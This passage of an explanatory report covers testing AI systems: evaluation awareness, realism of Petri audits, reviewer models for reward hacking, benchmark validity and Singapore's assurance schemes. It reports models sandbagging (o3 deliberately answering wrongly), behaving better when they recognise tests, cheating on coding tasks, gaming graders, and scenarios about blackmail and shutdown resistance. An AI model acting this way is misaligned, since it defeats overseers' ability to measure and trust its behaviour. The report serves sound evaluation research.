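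The guide also recommends reading some of the logs that the reviewer did not flag, although a few hundred of them may contain no cheating if it is rare. Measuring what a reviewer misses takes less work with planted cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to build known shortcuts into a test so that code can determine whether the agent took one. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 rows of labelled cases from eleven public datasets so that testers can compare reviewers on the same material. But a reviewer that catches every planted shortcut may still miss shortcuts that the testers did not think of.

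Like other graders, a new reviewer model needs a fresh check. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) tried three models as reviewers and reports that the choice of model "proved consequential".

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of whether a model would do something harmful, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only during the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Removing passages in which the model recognised a test increased its covert misbehaviour, and inserting such passages reduced it. The effects were statistically clear but explained only part of the behaviour.

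Other models may react less, as Jonnalagadda (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which similar edits had little effect on open models. Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer science questions wrongly because doing too well would count against it.

Some testers have decided that their results were unusable. Anthropic said it withheld full results from one set of extreme scenarios, which included blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often said that it was being tested and the company did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

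### Petri 2.0's realism measures

Petri's auditor model invents most of the test as it goes along, including the target's instructions and tool results, and the target can recognise the test from implausible details. To address this, Anthropic added a *realism classifier* in Petri 2.0. This model checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if the action seems implausible. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by adding specific names and places, removing wording that implied nobody was watching, and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious.

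Anthropic tried both measures on ten target models. For Claude models, the median reduction in spoken awareness of being tested was 21.7% with the revised seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so with both measures, a model that had mentioned testing in 20% of conversations would still do so in about 10.5%.

Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Staff read those conversations and found that some models had apparently overlooked the opportunity, which now came later and among mundane material. A tester who saw only the scores might have mistaken this for better behaviour.

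The classifier also has to leave alone any suspicious features that a test needs. For example, a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give the model that authority, even if that makes the scenario look odd. The shop's task is easier because it can use realistic order numbers and let simulated customers forget their purchase dates.

### Why silence proves little

Petri 2.0's figures cover only the test awareness that models stated. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall as well, but had no concrete evidence of how much. A model's written reasoning doesn't record everything that affects its answer, so the model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

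Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed that a model can behave differently in test-like situations without mentioning testing in its reasoning. They trained a coding model to use type hints (notes about what kind of data a program expects) more often in situations that looked like tests. They then resampled its reasoning until their detector found no mention of testing. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like situations. In a smaller experiment with another model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

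Heidari and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in six open models without this training. They measured how well a simple reading of each model's internal activity could separate test questions from real users' messages. They scored the readings by *AUROC*, the chance that a random test question gets a more test-like reading than a random real message, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Readings from each model's best layer scored above 0.7. But when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, a model grader found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

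The internal reading was also a poor predictor of which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Test questions differ from ordinary messages in subject and style, so the reading may partly reflect those differences. But when the researchers pushed the internal activity of four models in the test-like direction, the models mentioned testing more, which suggests that the reading captures something relevant.

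Anthropic also found unspoken awareness in a leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, and described the results in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, internal activity in about 29% of conversations suggested that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Awareness appeared only in the internal activity in 6.5% of individual turns, and only in the model's words in 0.8%.

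Digital Applied (2026) reports a similar finding from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In coding environments with a high risk of grader gaming, the model had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but did not affect the code itself.

The shop can't inspect the internal activity of a model it rents from a provider. But it can send the chatbot the same request with and without an obvious sign of testing, such as a "TEST" order number, and compare the offers. A difference would show that the sign matters. If the offers are the same, the chatbot may still be responding to other signs the shop hasn't noticed.

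### How realistic newer tests are

Another approach is to ask a model to tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest did best. The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

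*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a paired comparison instead. A model sees one record of a test and one of real use, and picks the one it thinks is real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the test, so 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat on programming tasks. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before, so in this case the less realistic tests had not underestimated cheating by much.

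In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the same resources left the rate near zero because the scenario itself revealed that it was a test. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources brought it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports the same obstacle in ordinary chat, where more natural user messages didn't make whole conversations more convincing.

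In September, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, published a more general method called *critique refinement*. The auditor drafts an action, a copy of the target model criticizes anything that looks artificial, and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the most realistic version. These are the win rates on 149 Petri seeds:

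| Target model | Standard Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Every model could still identify most of the tests. The method costs about as much as running the auditor for 235 turns instead of 30, and the conversations tend to drift from what the tester wanted to examine.

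Making the tests more realistic also changed the results. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests but more often complied when the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic tests, mainly because they no longer contained the situations that had led it to take drastic action.

A technique called Dish runs coding tests inside the software that developers really use, such as Claude Code. Anthropic describes Dish as an add-on to Petri 3.0, which the company has handed over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Dish raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but none of the other four models got above 3%.

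Models also mistake real use for tests. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests, and that it was most suspicious of real conversations with harmful requests. A model that mistakes a real emergency for a test may act as if its actions had no real consequences.

### Private questions and real conversations

Keeping test questions private is the most direct protection against leaked answers. In the Claude Opus 4.5 *System Card* (2025), Anthropic corrected a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, to say that it had trained the model on the public test questions as well as the public training questions. The corrected chart uses scores from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on.

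When test questions are private, outsiders can't check them for wrong answers, and testers have to replace any that leak, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. CAISI suggests sharing the logs for a representative subset and holding back the rest. The shop could write 50 new questions for each major test and store them where neither the chatbot nor the people tuning it can access them. The chatbot could still game the grader, and it could still recognise a private question as a test.

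Tests drawn from real use look less artificial. Williams and colleagues had a new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, but the earlier replies still came from another model. Li and colleagues found that such earlier replies affect how realistic a conversation looks. Conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model they tried, and the difference persisted even after they replaced the last nine messages.

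The shop can avoid this problem by testing only the chatbot's answer to a customer's first message. It would have to remove names and addresses, and restore the orders and date to what they were when the customer wrote. Otherwise, every customer who wrote three months ago would appear to be past the 60-day limit. To test longer conversations, the shop would have to keep the old chatbot's replies or simulate the customer's next message, and either could make the test easier to recognise.

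## What automated results can support in an assurance decision

Suppose the refund chatbot scores 97% on its test, and the bank that handles the shop's card payments must decide whether the chatbot is fit to answer customers and issue store credit. The score supports the conclusion that it is fit only if five other things are true, and any one of them can be false even if the other four are true.

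| What has to be true | How it could fail for the shop |
|---|---|
| The test measures the right quality | The criteria match the refund policy, but the policy denies refunds on faulty goods that the law requires |
| The inputs resemble real use | Gifts make up 4% of the test questions but 30% of customers' messages in January |
| The grades are sound | The grader passes every good reply and half of the bad ones, so only 94% of replies are really acceptable |
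| The threshold is justified | The shop picks 95% as its pass mark after seeing the score |
| The tested version is the one in use | A manager shortens the chatbot's instructions on the day of the launch |

The effect can be large even when all the grading is correct. If the chatbot is right on 98% of ordinary questions but only 70% of questions about gifts, it scores 97% on the suite and 90% in January.

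A shop can use customers' messages to check whether its test inputs are realistic, human labels to check whether the grades are sound, and good records to check whether it released what it tested. Somebody still has to decide what its chatbot ought to do and how many mistakes are tolerable, because testing can't settle either question.

### Does the test measure the right quality?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality people use it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Even a quality that sounds more concrete, such as "follows the refund policy", could mean that the chatbot makes the right offer, explains the conditions correctly or holds firm when a customer argues. A test that scores only the offer does not measure the other two.

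Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how published benchmarks deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out most of these. Twenty-nine experts then checked the remaining 522 and reviewed 445 of them.

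| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| All the tasks came from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Some of the tasks did | A further 27.0% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The paper compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| The paper uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
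| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested qualities, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 after correcting for chance). The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies publish outside conferences. It measured how often papers gave no evidence that their benchmarks were valid, but some of those benchmarks may still be valid, so it doesn't show how many are invalid.

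A benchmark can support one claim but not another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning, because its questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks of different qualities should agree less. Benchmarks that shared a safety label often ranked the models quite differently. Among capability benchmarks, rankings were often as similar between the "reasoning" and "knowledge" groups as within either group.

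Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, were closer to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models, so a reader could mistake good reasoning for fairness. However, weak agreement between two tests isn't enough to determine which is at fault, and both may be valid if they define bias differently.

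The shop could try a rough version of this check by running several models through both its refund suite and a simple test of counting days. If both tests rank the models in the same order, the suite may mostly be measuring date arithmetic. That would be useful to know before telling the bank that the chatbot "follows the policy".

### Seventeen applications in use

Most published benchmarks test models, but the shop has to vouch for an application with its own instructions, documents and customers. The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which AI Verify Foundation and IMDA ran in 2025, gives a rare view of how professional testers handle that difference. It paired the owners of 17 applications, nearly all in use, with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications, twelve for staff and five for the public, included a hospital's report summarizer, an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates.

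The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Public benchmarks don't cover one company's internal documents or the shop's refund policy. Instead, the testers simulated unusual situations for ten of the applications and used application-specific test data for nine. Finding or generating suitable data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17.

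People and model graders were the two most common ways to judge the outputs. The pilot's report gives counts of 14 for model graders and 13 for people in its text, but reverses them in its table totals. Most tests used both. Testers used people for small, specialized tests and to check the model graders.

A standard metric can measure the wrong thing, as two examples from the report show. A score for "faithfulness" may count the statements that a source document supports, or those that it doesn't contradict. If the refund chatbot promises free return postage and the policy doesn't mention postage, the reply fails under the first definition and passes under the second. A score for summary quality may give every fact equal weight, although a summary of a colonoscopy report is useless if it gets the number of polyps wrong.

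At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve also checked the steps that led to the final recommendation. It compared the facts the model extracted from each medical report with an expert's list, then used the decision tree in the medical guideline to determine what those facts implied. Ordinary code could do both checks, so the result depended less on a model grader. The shop could similarly check which purchase date the chatbot extracted, then have code apply the 30-day and 60-day limits.

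Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Deciding what to test took up so much of the schedule that little time remained to run the tests. The pilot is good evidence of how testers design tests for real applications. Because the organizers didn't ask to see the results, it doesn't show how many applications passed or whether the tests found the faults that later mattered.

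### Choosing the pass mark

IMDA drew on the pilot for its Starter Kit of January 2026. The kit tells organizations to set their thresholds before testing, so they decide what is acceptable before they know what would let them pass. Thresholds "should not be quietly changed to achieve a pass", but organizations may revise one after testing, for instance if they have added a safeguard that catches the same mistakes, as long as they document the evidence for the change.

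The kit sets no universal pass mark, because a wrong answer from a medical chatbot does more harm than one from a general enquiry service. It describes two ways to choose a pass mark. One is a *hard gate*, an absolute limit for severe or irreversible harm, where even rare failures are unacceptable. For illegal content, the kit sets the limit at zero failures on the benchmark, but accepts that a pass covers only the known cases. The shop might put a hard gate on revealing one customer's address to another. By the rule of three, the leak rate could still be as high as 1.5% after 200 tests without a leak.

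A *comparative threshold* requires the application to do at least as well as something else, such as the staff it replaces, a similar product, the underlying model or its own previous version. If the shop's staff get 4% of refund questions wrong, a chatbot that gets 3% wrong meets the threshold, provided both answered the same questions and were graded the same way. Their mistakes may still differ in kind, since an employee who isn't sure can ask a colleague before sending money.

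Litmus, a service that tests chatbots for Singapore's government agencies, uses 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies. By default, a chatbot passes if at least 95% of its replies are safe, so it could pass with 80 unsafe ones. The kit explains that most users won't attempt sophisticated attacks and that no application can resist every clever one. A single failure on a serious matter, such as advice that could mislead citizens, still requires investigation. Because the 95% threshold is based on a judgement about likely attackers, the shop would have no reason to use it for honest questions about headphones.

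The shop could start from the consequences instead. With 10,000 conversations a month and one refund decision in each, a 3% error rate means 300 wrong decisions a month. If a third of those wrongly deny a refund, 100 customers a month lose money that the shop owes them. The managers can then ask whether they would accept that many wrongful denials from their staff, and how many of those customers would complain in time for someone to correct the mistake.

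They also have to decide whether the score or the lower end of its margin of error must reach the threshold. If the chatbot gets 194 of 200 unrelated questions right, its score is 97%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 94%. It would pass a 95% threshold only if the rule used the score itself.

### When the tested version changes

Test results describe the chatbot as it was on the day of the test. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, the instructions, the design or any connected system. A smaller, targeted set may be enough for scheduled reviews. If complaints reveal subjects that the original test left out, the test needs new questions.

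The shop therefore has to identify the tested version precisely enough to notice a change. The record should include the model version, the full instructions, the policy text and the tools the chatbot can use, not just a label such as "the refund chatbot". The shop can then compare the record with the live system before relying on an old score.

A chatbot can become unfit for use even if it doesn't change. Suppose the shop extends its Christmas returns deadline to 31 January, but nobody updates the chatbot's copy of the policy. The chatbot would give the same replies as in the test, and they would still pass the old criteria, but it would wrongly tell some customers with valid claims that they were too late.

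### How much should people review?

Few testers would rely on people alone or on models alone. They disagree about how much human review is necessary, and at which stage.

The first argument for relying mainly on model graders is volume. In a guest article for the pilot's report, Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC accepts that expert reviewers are more reliable but calls getting statistically meaningful results from human assessment "nearly impossible and impractical". A model grader doesn't get tired, and the same grader can keep checking the application after its release. AI Verify Foundation adds that people can't check outputs in live use unless an organization keeps a person in the process permanently. Grading the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations by hand would take 83 to 167 hours at 30 seconds to a minute each. If only people did the grading, most conversations would in practice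 go unchecked.

That argument is convincing for live monitoring and for tests that a team repeats after every change. It is weaker for a single estimate of the failure rate, because people can grade a random sample. In the earlier example, the estimate of a 2% failure rate from 300 human labels had a margin of 1.6 percentage points, and adding 2,700 model grades narrowed that margin only to 1.4 points.

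Others think automation should do the screening and leave the decision to experts. IMDA tells testers that automated graders should supplement expert judgement, especially where the stakes are high, and that experts should test a smaller sample themselves and interpret some of the automatic results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers automated evaluation particularly valuable for screening alongside periodic human review. One of the pilot's organizers said in an article on the website of EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, that the technology "is not good enough for us to blindly trust".

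This arrangement uses scarce experts where their knowledge matters most, such as settling an ambiguous rule or recognizing that one false promise is more serious than ten clumsy sentences. At MagicSchool, for example, model graders flag replies and analysts decide whether to change the product. But experts who see only flagged replies never learn what the grader missed, so they also need a random sample of passes. AI Verify Foundation found that organizations accept the need for experts in theory but underestimate how much of the experts' time testing will take. In the pilot, access to experts was a problem for four of the 17 applications.

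A more fundamental objection is that automation influences what testers choose to measure. The Network warns of this "selection pressure" and wants testers to treat the decision to automate as a separate step in designing the test. A team that automates by default may end up measuring a convenient substitute for the quality it cares about, and every later improvement to the grader will then make the team more confident in the wrong measurement.

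Civil-rights groups make a related argument from experience in the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organizations sent to NIST on 31 March. NFHA had tested whether language models create or amplify racial bias when they recommend houses, including by steering buyers towards particular areas. It scored the results automatically, but manual checks of the raw data revealed invented information and faults in the prompt templates that the scoring had missed.

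The signatories say the most consequential decision comes before any scoring, when testers define what to measure. They ask NIST to recommend human review, red teaming and field tests in addition to automated benchmarks for high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and employment. They also want legal and compliance staff to help set the objectives. If the criteria omit steering, the grader won't flag it, and an expert who reads only the flags will never see it. The shop could have the same problem if customers who write in hesitant English tend to give up before getting the refunds they are owed. Each reply might comply with the policy, and no criterion would cover customers giving up.

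The letter gives no figures for how many faults the automated scoring missed or how serious they were. Several of its requests would also suit automation, such as checking whether a model gives different answers to identical requests from people of different races. Its evidence therefore better supports having people decide what to test and inspect raw results than having them grade every output.

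Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the published benchmarks they examined used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings. These figures are consistent with the worry about convenience, but they don't prove that automation drove the choice of subject, because some qualities do have exact answers. Desai and colleagues come closer to showing a distortion. They found that, in some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same scoring format, ranked models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same quality did.

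The disagreement depends largely on what automated tests miss and why. If most missed failures are grading errors, better graders and more human labels will reduce them, which favours wider automation. If most are cases that a grader can recognize as doubtful, sending those cases to experts is enough. If most are failures that no criterion covers, people have to read real conversations without a rubric. Neither the pilot nor the NFHA letter reports the counts needed to tell which of these is true.

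The shop can collect its own data by having two employees read 200 random customer conversations and write down anything that seems wrong before looking at the automatic grades. Suppose they find 12 problems, of which the grader flagged four, wrongly passed two and had no criterion for six. The shop should then spend its next week on the criteria before it pays for a better grader. Twelve cases are too few to estimate the proportions precisely, but each of the six problems without a criterion would be a new test case.

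### What official schemes require and offer

According to the Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets standards for model evaluations in an appendix to its safety and security chapter. Developers have to show that their results are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity means the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, such as a leaked answer. External validity means the result holds under real conditions, and reproducibility means another tester can repeat it. The code is for developers of general-purpose models, so a shop that builds a chatbot on such a model would still have to test its own application.

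In the United States, NIST offers a voluntary programme called the AI Technology Evaluation. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, organizations contribute non-public datasets, each with a meaningful task, developers submit their models, and NIST supplies common metrics and scoring. The first evaluations were due to start in August 2026, with image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Using non-public data makes leaked answers much less likely, but a good score on genomics images is not evidence of how well a model handles refund conversations.

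The British government's 2025 roadmap focuses on the market for outside testers and includes funding for new assurance methods. Customers have much the same difficulty hiring a competent tester as buying a reliable chatbot.

Singapore has gone further by accrediting testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot had asked for accreditation and common standards. They wanted two testers examining the same system to reach the same result. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and still matches applications with testers, according to the OECD policy database entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports 30 applications from 14 sectors since the pilot began.

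In April 2026, Singapore also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. It is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare (IMDA and EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). In October, IMDA added a second starter kit, for AI agents, which covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). Those checks would matter to the shop once its chatbot could issue credit by itself.

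IMDA presented the accreditation scheme alongside the new kit, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), and AI Verify Foundation has accredited the first group of firms. Under the criteria in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. They also check its record, finances and capacity to do the work. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The published criteria don't include checking whether two firms agree when they test the same system.

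The foundation says that accreditation shows a firm can assess a documented set of risks, but does not certify that any system the firm tests is safe. It also says that an assessment covers the system at the time of the test and excludes later changes, new kinds of risk and problems arising from connections to other companies' systems. The organization that commissions the test remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk. If the shop hired an accredited firm, the bank would have better grounds for trusting the 97%, but the shop would still have to justify its pass mark and show that the chatbot hadn't changed since the test.
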